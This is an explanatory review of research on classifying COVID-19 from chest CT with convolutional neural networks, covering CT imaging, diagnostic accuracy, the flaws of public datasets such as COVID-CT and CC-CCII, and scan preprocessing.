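# Classifying COVID-19 from chest CT with convolutional networks: dataset size, features, shortcuts and reproducibility

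## Chest CT, COVID-19 and the task given to the network

Computed tomography (CT) is an X-ray technique that produces cross-sectional images of the body. In the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic, hospitals short of laboratory tests used chest CT to look for pneumonia caused by the SARS-CoV-2 virus, and research groups began training computer programs to read the images. Most used convolutional neural networks (CNNs), already a standard method for classifying images. Hundreds of papers followed, many with reported accuracies above 95%. Most of those results did not hold when researchers tested the networks on images from other patients or another hospital, or tried to rebuild them from the published descriptions.

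Some of the problems in this research have little to do with computing. A CT image depends on the scanner's settings as well as on the patient, and papers have used "COVID-19 detection" for tasks that differ greatly in difficulty.

### What a CT scan records

In a CT examination, an X-ray tube circles the patient while detectors on the opposite side measure how much radiation gets through. A computer uses measurements from many angles to calculate how strongly each small block of tissue, or voxel, absorbs X-rays. This produces a stack of two-dimensional cross-sections called slices. A scan is the whole stack from one examination of one patient. Scans average about 260 slices in the dataset that Parsarad, Saeedizadeh and colleagues (2023) published with *Biased Deep Learning Methods in Detection of COVID-19 Using CT Images*. Many authors use "scan" for a single slice, so "2,000 scans" could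 come from 2,000 patients or about eight.

Scanners express absorption in Hounsfield units (HU). The European tumour-imaging guideline *FDG PET/CT* gives the formula, in which μ is the measured absorption of the tissue:

HU = 1,000 × (μ − μ_water) / μ_water

On the Hounsfield scale used in CT, water is 0 and air, which absorbs almost no X-rays, is −1000. Healthy lung is mostly air and measures around −850. Pneumonia is visible because fluid and cells replace air and raise the value.

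A scanner usually stores each value in 12 bits, which allows 4,096 levels, while a typical screen has 256 shades of grey. Radiologists therefore choose a display window. *A review of visualization techniques of post-mortem computed tomography data* explains that this spreads the greys over one range of HU and turns everything below it black and everything above it white. A common lung window runs from about −1350 to 150 HU, so one shade covers roughly six units. In a window meant for muscle and organs, the lungs appear black. Saving a slice as an ordinary picture file fixes the window permanently and discards the original values.

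Slice thickness and the reconstruction kernel also change the voxel values. Slice thickness determines how much tissue each voxel averages over, so in a thick slice a small hazy spot blends with the air around it. The reconstruction kernel is a filter that the computer applies while building the image. A sharp kernel brings out edges and noise, and a soft one smooths both. In patients assessed for chronic lung disease, *The Impact of CT Reconstruction Parameters on Emphysema Index Quantification* found that median HU rose by about 7.8 for every extra millimetre of thickness, and that one family of kernels gave values about 50 HU lower than another. Even a single hospital may use different scanners. In *Correlation of chest CT and RT-PCR testing for coronavirus disease 2019 (COVID-19)*, Ai, Yang and colleagues (2020) studied 1,014 patients in Wuhan who were scanned on machines from three manufacturers.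 The network's input contains the effects of these differences along with the signs of disease.

### What COVID-19 pneumonia looks like

Radiologists describe COVID-19 on chest CT using a few recurring signs. Ground-glass opacity is a hazy patch through which the blood vessels remain visible, because the air spaces have only partly filled. Consolidation is a dense patch that hides the vessels, because the air spaces have filled completely. Crazy paving is ground-glass opacity with a mesh of fine lines over it.

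The mixture changes with time. *Radiological approaches to COVID-19 pneumonia* divides the course into four stages, counted from the first symptom:

- Days 0–4: ground-glass opacity near the outer edge of the lower lobes, on one side or both.
- Days 5–8: spread to several lobes on both sides, with crazy paving and some consolidation.
- Days 9–13: the largest affected area, with consolidation more common and denser.
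- Day 14 onward: consolidation clears and crazy paving disappears, though extensive ground-glass opacity can remain.

According to *Imaging of COVID-19 pneumonia*, the pneumonia may take more than four weeks to clear, and many patients with a positive virus test have a completely normal scan at first. Some infected people may never develop visible pneumonia. *The Role of Chest Imaging in Patient Management during the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Rubin, Ryerson and colleagues, 2020), written for the Fleischner Society, an international group of chest specialists, cites a finding that CT showed pneumonia in 54% of 82 infected passengers without symptoms from the cruise ship Diamond Princess.

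A scan labelled "COVID-19" can thus show a normal lung, a faint haze, a dense white patch or a healing one. Public health policy partly determines which of these is most common in a dataset. Authorities in Wuhan urged people to come to hospital early, whereas New Yorkers were told to stay at home until their symptoms were advanced. Rubin and colleagues note that in New York even plain chest X-rays were often abnormal when patients arrived. A network trained and tested on late cases has an easier task than one that must find early cases.

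### Why hospitals turned to CT

The standard laboratory test for infection is RT-PCR, which detects the virus's RNA in a swab or other specimen. It almost never gives a positive result for another virus, but in practice it misses infected people. Rubin and colleagues cite early reports from Wuhan that put its sensitivity, the share of infected people who test positive, at between 37% and 71%. A poor swab, careless handling or a specimen from the wrong stage of the illness can cause a miss. A negative result can take up to four days to turn positive, according to the *Radiological Society of North America Expert Consensus Document on Reporting Chest CT*. Kits were also scarce, and in April 2020 laboratories took from 6 to more than 48 hours to return a result. Hospitals already owned CT scanners, and a chest scan takes minutes.

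For a short time, China made CT part of the official diagnosis. Under the fifth edition of the national protocol, Hubei province could count a suspected patient with signs of pneumonia on CT as "clinically diagnosed". When the province added this group to its confirmed cases, the daily count of new cases jumped to 14,840, of which 13,332 were clinical diagnoses (Xinhua, *China's Hubei reports jump in new cases of COVID-19*, 2020). The University of Hong Kong's School of Public Health notes that some of those patients had fallen ill days or weeks earlier. On 19 February, a week after the change, the sixth edition withdrew the category and again required RT-PCR or gene sequencing. A case recorded as "confirmed" in Hubei that week may therefore lack a positive virus test.

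Radiologists elsewhere were wary of using CT to diagnose COVID-19. In guidance updated on 22 March 2020, the American College of Radiology (ACR, 2020) advised against CT for screening or as a first-line test, partly because the findings overlap with those of influenza, H1N1, SARS and MERS. It also warned that a normal scan does not rule out infection. The Fleischner panel rejected routine screening of people without symptoms, but allowed doctors in overwhelmed hospitals without rapid tests to presume COVID-19 in a seriously ill patient with a typical scan. By June, WHO's *Use of chest imaging in COVID-19* (2020) suggested imaging for diagnosis only if RT-PCR was unavailable, delayed, or negative despite strong suspicion, and then alongside clinical and laboratory data. WHO rated the evidence for this as low in certainty. These recommendations left a fairly narrow role for a program that reads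 CT.

### Counting errors against an imperfect reference

Researchers evaluate a reader, human or machine, by comparing its diagnoses with a reference test, here RT-PCR. True positives (TP) are infected patients whom the reader calls positive, and false negatives (FN) are infected patients whom it calls negative. False positives (FP) are uninfected patients whom the reader calls positive, and true negatives (TN) are uninfected patients whom it calls negative. Sensitivity is the share of infected patients called positive, TP / (TP + FN). Specificity is the share of uninfected patients called negative, TN / (TN + FP). Accuracy is the share of all diagnoses that are correct, (TP + TN) / (TP + FN + FP + TN).

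Radiologists classified the scans in both rows below. The first row comes from Wuhan at the height of its outbreak, and the second comes from *CT in relation to RT-PCR in diagnosing COVID-19 in The Netherlands*, which enrolled 193 patients prospectively.

| Study | TP | FN | FP | TN | Sensitivity | Specificity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ai and colleagues | 580 | 21 | 308 | 105 | 97% | 25% | 68% |
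| *CT in relation to RT-PCR in diagnosing COVID-19 in The Netherlands* | 74 | 9 | 35 | 75 | 89% | 68% | 77% |

Accuracy alone is easy to misread. Of the Wuhan patients, 59% had a positive RT-PCR, so a reader who called everyone infected would have reached 59% accuracy.

CT's low specificity in the Wuhan study is partly due to errors in RT-PCR, the test it was compared against. Ai and colleagues reviewed the 308 patients with false-positive CT results, using symptoms, CT features and follow-up scans, and judged 147 highly likely to have COVID-19 and another 103 probable cases. Counting those 250 as infected would raise specificity from 25% to 64%. But the review also relied on CT, so it cannot independently confirm that the CT results were correct.

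Antibody tests offer a more independent check. *Ruling out COVID-19 by chest CT at emergency admission* followed 165 patients when few people were infected. With RT-PCR alone as the reference, CT found all five infected patients. Antibody tests then identified eight more, six with positive scans and two with negative scans, so CT had found 11 of 13.

A network trained on RT-PCR labels inherits these errors, since some of its controls are infected. In the two-class version of their dataset, Parsarad and colleagues instead label a slice as COVID-19 if it contains ground-glass opacity. A network trained on these labels learns to detect that radiological sign, which is related to the infection but not the same thing.

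### Three tasks under one name

The easiest version of "COVID-19 detection" is distinguishing infected patients from people with healthy lungs. Any opacity is enough to separate the two groups, so a program that only measured how much of the lung was no longer filled with air would do well. A classifier trained on this task has little clinical use, because people with healthy lungs and no symptoms rarely have a chest CT.

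Telling COVID-19 from other pneumonia is much harder. Both groups have opacities, so only the texture, shape and position of the opacities can help. In *Diagnostic performance of chest CT in differentiating COVID-19 from other causes*, three radiologists read 180 scans with ground-glass opacity and classified 59%, 69% and 77% of them correctly. Their specificity was 31–61% when the controls included other viral pneumonias and 53–70% when these were left out. Influenza is particularly hard to distinguish from COVID-19. In *COVID-19 Pandemic and Upcoming Influenza Season*, experts comparing the two correctly classified about 80% of the COVID-19 cases but only 50–60% of the influenza cases.

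The *Radiological Society of North America Expert Consensus Document on Reporting Chest CT* cites a more encouraging study, in which six of seven radiologists reached a specificity of 93–100% against other viral infections. The choice of controls probably explains part of the difference, since a set made up entirely of ground-glass cases leaves out the pneumonias that are easy to distinguish from COVID-19.

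The task is different again in an emergency department, as with the Dutch patients in the table. Everyone with a cough or fever comes in, including people with clear lungs, people with bacterial pneumonia or heart failure, and people with COVID-19 whose scans look normal. Changing the network architecture can't solve the problem of infected patients with normal scans. The Cochrane review *Thoracic imaging tests for the diagnosis of COVID-19* (2022) pooled 69 studies of chest CT in 28,285 people with suspected infection and found a sensitivity of 86.9% and a specificity of 78.3%. In people without symptoms, sensitivity fell to 55.7%. The reviewers concluded that CT may be better for ruling out COVID-19 than for distinguishing it from other respiratory illness, though they had doubts about the reference standard in 65% of all the studies they included.

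A network's score on one of these tasks is therefore weak evidence of how it would perform on another. A network that responds to any opacity could score close to 100% when distinguishing COVID-19 from healthy lungs, but then flag nearly every influenza patient in a winter ward as having COVID-19.

Yang, He and colleagues (2020) report a conversation with a radiologist at Tongji Hospital in Wuhan in *COVID-CT-Dataset*, the paper behind a widely used public collection of CT slices taken from figures in preprints. The radiologist told them that CT can show that a patient has viral pneumonia but not which virus caused it. During an outbreak this hardly matters, because most viral pneumonia is then COVID-19. Outside an outbreak, the same image is much weaker evidence of COVID-19. Some reader studies suggest that the pattern does carry at least some information about the cause. Still, a network's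 usefulness depends on what else is circulating, which the scan doesn't show.

### The network and its data

A CNN turns an image into a prediction by sliding small filters over it and combining their responses. The filters start with arbitrary values, or with values from earlier training on photographs, and an algorithm gradually adjusts them to bring the output closer to the correct label. For a COVID-19 classifier, the output is usually a score between 0 and 1 for each slice or scan, and the researchers choose a cut-off above which they call the case positive.

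Developing a network this way requires three separate sets of data. Researchers use the training data to set the filter values and the validation data to make their own choices, such as how long to train and which version to keep. They should use the test data only once, at the end, because every decision influenced by the test results makes the final score look better than it should. Yang and colleagues trained on slices from preprints and, in their final model, on some original hospital images. They tuned on a validation set and measured performance on a test set of 173 COVID-19 slices and 168 others.

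"Validation" also has a second meaning. Internal validation tests a model on held-out data from the same hospitals, websites or collections as the training data, and external validation tests it on data from sources not used in training. The final model of Yang and colleagues had only internal validation, because its COVID-19 test slices came from a collection that had also supplied training slices.

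Lowering the cut-off increases sensitivity, because more infected patients are detected, but reduces specificity, because there are more false alarms. The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC) summarizes performance over all cut-offs. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. A network with a high AUC can still have mediocre accuracy if the cut-off is badly placed. In an earlier experiment by Yang and colleagues, DenseNet-169 had an AUC of 0.90 but classified only 79.5% of the test slices correctly.

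Early results looked promising. The review *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Radiology* describes an experiment by Bai and colleagues in which a network distinguished COVID-19 from other pneumonia with 96% accuracy, compared with 85% for six radiologists with at least ten years' experience. Yang and colleagues reported an AUC of 0.98 and an accuracy of 0.89, which their radiologist considered "good enough for clinical usage". However, the COVID-19 test slices came from four patients, and the controls had lung cancer or normal lungs; none had other types of pneumonia.

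## Collecting the scans: the public datasets

Hospitals seldom release their patients' scans, so most groups training networks in 2020 used one of a few public collections. The first collections contained whatever images their creators could get. Yang and colleagues took images from preprints, which are papers posted before peer review. Soares, Angelov and colleagues, in *SARS-CoV-2 CT-scan dataset*, released 2,482 images from 120 patients in São Paulo.

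Collections of whole scans followed, including CC-CCII, published by a consortium of Chinese hospitals. *COVID-19 CT-Scans Dataset* (Rahimzadeh, Attar and Sakhaei, 2020) introduced COVID-CTset, from a medical centre in Sari, Iran. *MOSMEDDATA* (Morozov, Andreychenko and colleagues, 2020) presented scans from Moscow's municipal hospitals. Gunraj, Wang and Wong (2020) selected slices from CC-CCII to build COVIDx-CT, described in *COVIDNet-CT*. *COVID-CT-MD, COVID-19 computed tomography scan dataset applicable in machine learning* (Afshar, Heidarian and colleagues, 2021) documented a smaller set from Tehran in unusual detail. The largest collection in the table below is STOIC, which contains scans from 20 French university hospitals and is described in Grand Challenge's *The STOIC Dataset*.

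The table uses the dataset creators' own counts where they published them. Most of the other counts come from two 2021 papers that compared the datasets before training models on them: *Automated Model Design and Benchmarking of 3D Deep Learning Models for COVID-19* (He, Wang and colleagues) and *Deep Learning–Based COVID-19 Pneumonia Classification Using Chest CT Images* (Nguyen, Kay and colleagues). Hospitals store scans as DICOM files, which hold the voxel values and the scanner's settings. NIfTI and mha files also hold whole volumes.

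| Dataset | Patients | Scans | Slices | Positives | Negatives | Format | Known faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-CT | 216 positive, 55 negative | Single slices only | 349 positive, 463 or 397 negative | Figures in preprints | Teaching websites, journal articles, a lung cancer dataset | Pictures | HU values lost; counts disagree |
| SARS-CoV-2 CT-scan | 120 | Not given | 2,482 | 60 patients, São Paulo | 60 patients with other lung disease, São Paulo | Pictures of printed scans | No standard size or contrast; no patient details |
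| CC-CCII | 4,154 | 6,752 | 617,775 | Chinese hospitals | Other pneumonia and normal lungs, same consortium | Mixed | Damaged, repeated and disordered slices |
| COVIDx-CT | 1,489 | Not given | 104,009 | CC-CCII | CC-CCII | Single slices | Not independent of CC-CCII |
| COVID-CTset | 377 | 526 or 1,349 | 63,849 | 95 patients, Sari | 282 people with normal lungs, Sari | 16-bit TIFF | No other lung disease |
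| MosMedData | 1,110 | 1,110 | 46,411 | 856 graded CT-1 to CT-4, Moscow | None confirmed; 254 graded CT-0 | NIfTI | No laboratory labels; nine in ten slices missing |
| COVID-CT-MD | 305 | 305 | Whole scans | 169 patients, Tehran | 60 other pneumonia, 76 normal, Tehran | DICOM | Labels depend partly on the image |
| STOIC | 10,735 | One each | Whole scans | 6,448 with positive RT-PCR | The other patients, same hospitals | mha | Only 2,000 patients public |

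### Images and patients

The datasets rank differently by slices and by patients. COVID-CTset has more slices than MosMedData, but MosMedData has almost three times as many patients. The mismatch is larger among COVID-19 cases. According to the review *AI-Empowered Computational Examination of Chest Imaging for COVID-19 Treatment*, COVID-CTset has 15,589 COVID-19 images from 95 patients. That is about 45 times as many COVID-19 images as COVID-CT has, from fewer than half as many patients.

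COVID-CT has an average of 1.6 images per infected patient. The averages per patient in the other collections are about 21 for São Paulo, 42 for MosMedData, 70 for COVIDx-CT, 149 for CC-CCII and 169 for COVID-CTset. Two slices a few millimetres apart show nearly the same piece of lung, so a network learns little from the second that it didn't learn from the first. For this reason, Yang and colleagues argued that their dataset, COVID-CT, was more diverse than COVID-Seg, a public set of scans with 379 images from 20 infected patients.

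Papers sometimes describe CT slices as scans or even as patients. Soares and colleagues call their 2,482 slices "CT scans", and *A Hybrid Deep Learning CNN Model for Enhanced COVID-19 Detection* (2025) still describes the collection as 2,481 CT scans from 120 patients. The São Paulo group later enlarged it to 4,173 images from 210 patients, according to *A large dataset of real patients CT scans for COVID-19 identification* (2020). Of those images, 1,247 show other lung diseases, at an average of 16 per patient, so they come from roughly 80 people. *PrepNet* (2022), which used the enlarged set, reports leaving out "the 1,247 pulmonary diseased patients".

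Dialameh, Hamzeh and colleagues (2020), in *Screening COVID-19 Based on CT/CXR Images*, present CT-COV19, with 8,500 positive images from 500 patients, as the largest public dataset by number of COVID-19 samples. Their comparison table lists another dataset with about 15,000 positive images from 95 patients, so the claim holds only if samples are counted as patients. They report only the number of images in each of the training, validation and test sets.

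### COVID-CT, from preprint to test set

Yang and colleagues built the COVID-CT dataset from 760 preprints about COVID-19, posted on medRxiv and bioRxiv between 19 January and 25 March 2020. They used a program to extract the figures and captions from the PDF files, then picked out the CT images by hand and split figures with several panels into single images. They read each caption to decide whether the patient had COVID-19 and, if the caption was unclear, looked for the passage in the preprint that discussed the figure. This produced 349 positive images from 216 patients. Age was available for 169 of these patients and sex for 137.

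A slice copied from a PDF loses its HU values, has fewer bits per pixel and usually has a lower resolution. The preprints also use different display windows, so the same haze can appear dark grey in one figure and pale in another. Image heights range from 153 to 1,853 pixels. Case reports normally show the slice where the disease is clearest, so faint and early pneumonia is probably underrepresented.

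Yang and colleagues took 195 negative images from MedPix, an online database of teaching cases, 202 from journal articles in PubMed Central, 36 from LUNA, a dataset of lung cancer scans, and 30 from the radiology website Radiopaedia. These add up to 463, the figure in their abstract and conclusion, but they give 397 in their introduction, and many later papers, including *PrepNet*, use that number. The patient counts are also unclear. By source they are 17, 55, 55 and 2, which makes 129 if no patient appears twice, but the stated total is 55. He and colleagues list a study with the same 349 positive and 397 negative images but only 143 patients, fewer than the 216 infected patients alone. Two papers that both report using COVID-CT may therefore have used different versions of it.

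After the first release, critics objected that the images had lost quality and that a few selected slices could not represent a whole scan. Yang and colleagues asked their radiologist at Tongji Hospital about both objections, and the doctor thought neither problem would much affect diagnosis. Experienced radiologists, the doctor said, can diagnose from a smartphone photograph of a scan, and a single slice often contains enough information. This is reasonable for human readers but doesn't settle the matter for a network, which may pick up differences in sharpness or contrast that a radiologist has learned to ignore.

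The group also changed its method, keeping the preprint images for training and using original hospital images for validation and testing. It found that training on the 349 preprint images gave better results than training on 118 original ones, but 118 preprint images gave worse results than 118 originals.

The new test set addressed the complaint about quality, but no collection supplied both classes, so an image's source alone gives its label. The positive images all came from four COVID-Seg patients, an average of 43 each, which was a weak choice by the group's own argument about diversity. The negatives were 164 images from 19 patients in LUNA and four from one patient on Radiopaedia. A program that could tell COVID-Seg images from the others, by their contrast or sharpness for example, would classify all 341 test images correctly without detecting any signs of pneumonia.

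The validation set has the same arrangement, with 88 positives from COVID-Seg and 64 negatives from LUNA and Radiopaedia, so any tuning on it would favour such a program. COVID-Seg also supplied some of the final model's positive training images, and LUNA some of the negative ones, so the network could have learned the link between source and label.

The published results do not show that the network learned to recognise the source of a scan. When Yang and colleagues added the COVID-Seg images to the training set, accuracy fell from 79.5% to 74.5%. When the network also received an outline of the lungs, adding the images raised accuracy slightly, from 85.0% to 86.2%. A network that had learned to recognise the source should have gained much more. But a test set built this way cannot distinguish a network that finds pneumonia from one that recognises the collection, which limits what can be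 concluded from the reported accuracy of 89%.

### What cleaning left of CC-CCII

CC-CCII has a better origin because its scans came directly from hospitals. Nguyen et al. list six, in five parts of China. The scans show COVID-19, other pneumonia and normal lungs. However, He et al. found five kinds of fault in the files of the first version: damaged data, inconsistent data types, repeated and noisy slices, slices in the wrong order, and lungs segmented in only some slices.

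Repeated slices inflate the image count and give some patients extra weight. Slices in the wrong order hardly matter to a network that reads one slice at a time, but a three-dimensional network treats neighbouring slices as neighbouring tissue, so it learns from false anatomy. Inconsistent value scales are harder to notice. Nguyen and colleagues found that most CC-CCII data used HU or similar CT numbers, but some had values from 0 to 255. They warn that this coarser scale may have affected how well their networks transferred to other datasets.

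He and colleagues removed the damaged, repeated and noisy data by hand, isolated the lungs in the slices that still showed the whole chest, and converted everything to PNG files. They named the result Clean-CC-CCII.

| | Original | After cleaning | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slices | 617,775 | 340,190 | 45% |
| Scans | 6,752 | 3,993 | 41% |
| Patients | 4,154 | 2,698 | 35% |

Cleaning removed more than a third of the patients, so the faults must often have affected all of a patient's data and not just some slices. Anyone who trained on the first version without checking it had much less usable data than the published size. The cleaned version has 916 patients with COVID-19, 964 with other pneumonia and 818 with normal lungs.

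Gunraj and colleagues handled the mixture of cut-out and whole slices in the opposite way. They dropped every scan with the background already removed, because the contrast between the lungs and the blank area around them could bias a model. Both solutions make the images uniform, but they produce quite different training data from the same patients, with only the lungs visible in one case and the chest wall, heart and scanner table also visible in the other.

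Cleaning could not restore information missing from the release, which does not name the scanner manufacturers. Nguyen and colleagues also could not find out which hospital had supplied which scan. They suspected that if one hospital had distinctive image quality and supplied many of the scans, a network might have learned to recognise that hospital, but nobody can check this without knowing where each scan came from.

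### One source under several names

COVIDx-CT and Clean-CC-CCII have different makers and sizes, but both come from CC-CCII. Gunraj and colleagues credit the China National Center for Bioinformation in their abstract and name the CC-CCII consortium only later, where they describe how they built COVIDx-CT. Someone who read only the abstracts could easily mistake the two datasets for separate collections.

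Gunraj et al. placed each patient in only one of their training, validation and test sets, so the division is sound within COVIDx-CT. For Clean-CC-CCII, He et al. made their own division of the same underlying patients. A network trained on the COVIDx-CT training set and tested on Clean-CC-CCII could therefore be tested on patients from its own training set, and the researchers would report the result as external validation.

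Researchers call a dataset "Frankenstein" when it is assembled from other datasets and released under a new name. COVIDx-CT is a mild case, built from one other dataset that its makers disclose. Chest X-ray research has worse examples. The makers of one dataset merged several collections without noticing that one already contained another. In a different study, the researchers tested their model on a supposedly external dataset that included both of the collections they had trained on.

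CT researchers have also merged public datasets. *Ensemble classification of integrated CT scan datasets in detecting COVID-19* describes a "new database" of 11,407 images from three of them. It includes the São Paulo images, which are digital scans of printed CT pictures with no fixed size, and COVID-CTset images at 256 × 256 pixels, whose originals are 512 × 512. Another group that downloads such a mixture has to trace the origins of all three sources to know which datasets are still independent enough for testing.

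A dataset can also get a second name through a competition. *Recognition of COVID-19 from CT Scans Using Two-Stage Deep-Learning-Based Approach* used SPGC-COVID, a dataset from a 2021 challenge with 171 COVID-19 patients, 60 with other pneumonia and 76 with normal lungs. Afshar and colleagues report 169, 60 and 76 for COVID-CT-MD, which was collected over the same months. The two are almost certainly the same collection, differing by two COVID-19 patients.

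Later papers sometimes describe the public datasets incorrectly. *PrepNet* attributes COVID-CT to Tongji Hospital in Wuhan, but the hospital's only connection to it was a radiologist whom Yang and colleagues consulted. The same paper lists 768 images of healthy patients in the enlarged São Paulo set, while the dataset's own record lists 758. These small errors are harmless in themselves, but they show that many users did not go back to the original source. Someone who believed that COVID-CT came from one hospital would have no reason to worry that it mixes images from journals, websites and lung cancer scans.

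### Uncertain labels

Several public datasets have labels weaker than an RT-PCR result. COVID-CT labels are based on figure captions, and MosMedData labels on the scan's appearance and the doctor's judgement. According to *A head-to-head comparison of the intra- and interobserver agreement*, the Moscow patients had diagnosis code U07.2, which doctors use for COVID-19 without laboratory confirmation.

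Morozov and colleagues graded the severity of each scan from CT-0 to CT-4. CT-0 scans are not consistent with pneumonia, though the patients may still have been infected. CT-1 includes scans with ground-glass opacity in up to a quarter of the lung, as well as scans with no visible signs from patients whose symptoms and contacts suggested COVID-19. Some of the 684 scans graded CT-1 may therefore look normal.

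Researchers have treated these grades differently. Nguyen and colleagues left out the 254 scans graded CT-0 because some could have come from infected people. He and colleagues used the same scans as their "normal" class, so their networks learned to tell scans with visible pneumonia from scans without it. Their best network reached 82% accuracy, but labelling every scan positive would have reached 77%, because the test set had 255 positive and 76 normal scans.

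MosMedData also contains only every tenth image of each scan. The original slices were 1 to 1.5 mm thick, so the remaining ones are roughly a centimetre apart, and a small patch of haze can fall between them.

Afshar and colleagues took more care, but their labels are partly circular. Three radiologists classified each patient in COVID-CT-MD by imaging findings, clinical findings and exposure to the virus, and assigned the COVID-19 label only if all three criteria pointed to it. They agreed in 88.9% of cases, and the majority decided the rest. RT-PCR results exist for only some of the patients, because Iran had few tests early in the outbreak. Because the label requires imaging findings, an infected patient with a normal scan cannot enter the COVID-19 group, so good performance on the dataset shows only that a network can find COVID-19 that radiologists can see.

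In 54 of the COVID-19 scans, a radiologist marked the slices that showed infection, which made up between 7% and 86% of the slices, depending on the scan. Copying the patient's label onto every slice for training would mislabel 93% of the slices in the mildest of these scans. For patients with pneumonia, Gunraj and colleagues avoided this by using only slices marked as abnormal. Their network's score therefore applies to preselected slices, which are easier to classify than a whole scan.

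### Choosing the controls

The choice of controls determines which of the tasks in the previous section a network learns. COVID-CTset has only people with normal lungs as controls, which makes its task the easiest. The São Paulo controls had other lung diseases, which is closer to the problem doctors face, but the hospitals withheld the patients' characteristics on ethical grounds, so outsiders can't tell whether those controls had pneumonia, emphysema or tumours.

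In CT-COV19, only 754 of 13,505 images show other pneumonia. Dialameh and colleagues suggest that "one can easily find plenty of such samples via the Internet". Adding them would repeat the weakness of the COVID-CT test set, because most of the other-pneumonia images would come from sources that supplied no COVID-19 images. *COVID19-CT-dataset* (Shakouri, Bakhshali and colleagues, 2021) provides scans of more than 1,000 patients from Mashhad, all with confirmed COVID-19, so users must also look elsewhere for controls. Nguyen and colleagues warn that taking positives from one source and negatives from another is likely to introduce "an uncorrectable bias".

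Careful groups have sometimes accepted a little confounding between source and diagnosis. *Is the generalizability of a developed artificial intelligence algorithm for COVID-19* used 1,092 scans that a European consortium collected from patients with suspected infection and known RT-PCR results, 580 positive and 512 negative. To balance the classes, the consortium added 194 scans from the National Lung Screening Trial, an American study of lung cancer screening, so more than a quarter of the negatives came from a source with no positives.

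Scans from before the pandemic can be reliably labelled as negative, because a patient scanned in early 2019 did not have COVID-19. Nguyen and colleagues used such scans as controls in their own hospital's dataset. Their 101 infected patients were scanned within seven days of diagnosis, between March and November 2020, and their 236 controls were scanned between March and May 2019. Half of the controls showed signs that suggested infection, and the researchers matched the controls to the infected patients by age and sex. *Performance of AI Approaches for COVID-19 Diagnosis Using Chest CT Scans*, a study of 1,591 scans from China and Germany, drew its controls from patients scanned between 2016 and 2019 and from later patients who had a negative RT-PCR.

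The drawback is that the two classes then come from different periods. A new scanner, a software update or a different scanning protocol between 2019 and 2020 would affect the scans of only one class. Matching by age and sex does not correct for this, but using the same hospital and scanners reduces the problem.

Excluding doubtful controls can also make a test easier. Afshar and colleagues left out some patients from late 2019 whose scans resembled COVID-19, because Iran did not report its first case until February 2020. This avoided possible mislabelling, but if those patients had other illnesses, they were the hardest available controls to distinguish from COVID-19.

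The crudest mistake involved age and occurred in chest X-ray research. Many groups compared adults with COVID-19 to pneumonia controls from a popular public collection, without mentioning that the collection consists of children aged one to five. A network could separate the two groups by chest size or rib shape. CT collections can also have age differences, though smaller ones. In COVID-CT-MD, the average age is 52 for COVID-19 patients, 58 for patients with other pneumonia and 43 for people with normal lungs.

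STOIC comes closest to the situation in which a doctor would use a network. According to *Study of Thoracic CT in COVID-19*, it includes people who came to the emergency departments of 20 hospitals with suspected COVID-19 in March and April 2020 and had both a CT scan and RT-PCR. Infected and uninfected patients therefore came from the same departments and the same period. The 60% who tested positive include people whose first test was negative but who tested positive within a week. Some of the remaining 40% may still have had the virus. The organisers released data from 2,000 patients and kept more than 8,000 others back for testing and private training.

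### What to record for each patient

No public dataset in the table gives everything that a later user needs, but several makers recorded useful parts of it. Combined, their practice suggests the following record for each patient:

- **Identity and origin.** One code should follow the patient through every scan and slice, alongside the hospital's name, the dataset version and any other public collection that contains the same person. With such codes, a user could have spotted the overlap between COVIDx-CT and Clean-CC-CCII in minutes.
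- **The original scan.** Afshar and colleagues supply complete DICOM volumes in HU, with slice thickness, tube voltage, exposure and reconstruction kernel. All their images came from one scanner model, which removes one source of difference but gives a network no practice with other machines.
- **The patient and the reason for the scan.** They also recorded age, sex, weight, symptoms, medical history and the reason for scanning. The number of days since the first symptom belongs here too.
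- **The evidence for the label.** In a release of 120 scans from COVID-negative patients, the Radiological Society of North America, or RSNA, lists the test result, the source of the specimen and whether the patient had symptoms. A control with pneumonia needs the laboratory finding that identified the cause.
- **Each reader's opinion.** Afshar and colleagues published the three radiologists' labels separately, so users can find the disputed cases instead of seeing only the majority decision.
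- **The outcome.** Radboud University Medical Center's *STOIC2021 Training* includes a label for whether the patient died or needed a breathing tube within a month.

Privacy limits what hospitals can release, but they can release more than the São Paulo dataset might suggest. Afshar and colleagues removed or obscured names, dates and comments and replaced the patient numbers with new ones, but kept age, sex, scanner type and scan settings. A collector who must delete the dates can still publish the number of days between symptoms, test and scan.

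## Turning scans into features with a convolutional network

A CNN cannot use a scan as a hospital stores it. Most networks need a fixed-size block of small numbers, but the number of slices differs between patients, and the values run from −1,000 HU for air to well over 1,000 HU for dense bone. Researchers therefore decide which values, which part of the body and how much detail to keep. Layers of filters then turn the block into features, which are numbers that summarise the image, and a final layer turns the features into a prediction.

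### Preparing the scan

Preparation usually begins with clipping, which replaces every value outside a chosen range with the nearest limit. Weber-Hamacher, Jaiswal and colleagues (2026), in *Parallel Training Using a CNN-DNN Architecture for Accelerated Development of Diagnostic Models*, limited 300 German scans to between −1000 and 400 HU, which keeps the differences within the lung and suppresses much denser structures. Rescaling that range to run from 0 to 1 gives each voxel the value

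x = (HU + 1,000) / 1,400

Healthy lung at −850 HU becomes 0.11, a ground-glass opacity at −600 becomes 0.29, and muscle at 40 becomes 0.74. Everything above 400, mostly bone and metal, becomes 1. The input format can determine whether a network learns at all. He and colleagues could not get any of their networks to train on MosMedData's original NIfTI files, so they had to convert the files to PNG images. They suspected that the information lost in conversion had lowered the networks' accuracy.

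Many groups then segment the lungs, using a separate program to mark the lung voxels and blanking out the rest. Yang and colleagues' network became more accurate when it also received an outline of the lungs. *Artificial intelligence for the detection of COVID-19 pneumonia on chest CT* describes a system that located the lungs before classifying them. The system was trained on 1,280 patients from several countries. On 1,337 other patients, it reached up to 90.8% accuracy, with 84% sensitivity and 93% specificity.

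Segmentation can also remove diseased tissue, because consolidation at the edge of the lung is about as dense as the chest wall and a program may cut both away together. Some groups keep the whole body in the image instead. Weber-Hamacher and colleagues cropped each scan to the outline of the body, and Gunraj and colleagues erased everything outside the body after their early networks had relied on the scanner table.

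The last step is resizing, often to 224 × 224 pixels, a common size for networks designed for photographs. A CT slice normally has 512 × 512 pixels, so resizing leaves about one pixel for every five. If the slice is 350 mm wide, each pixel's width grows from about 0.7 mm to 1.6 mm. A large hazy patch remains visible, but the fine lines of crazy paving may blur into it.

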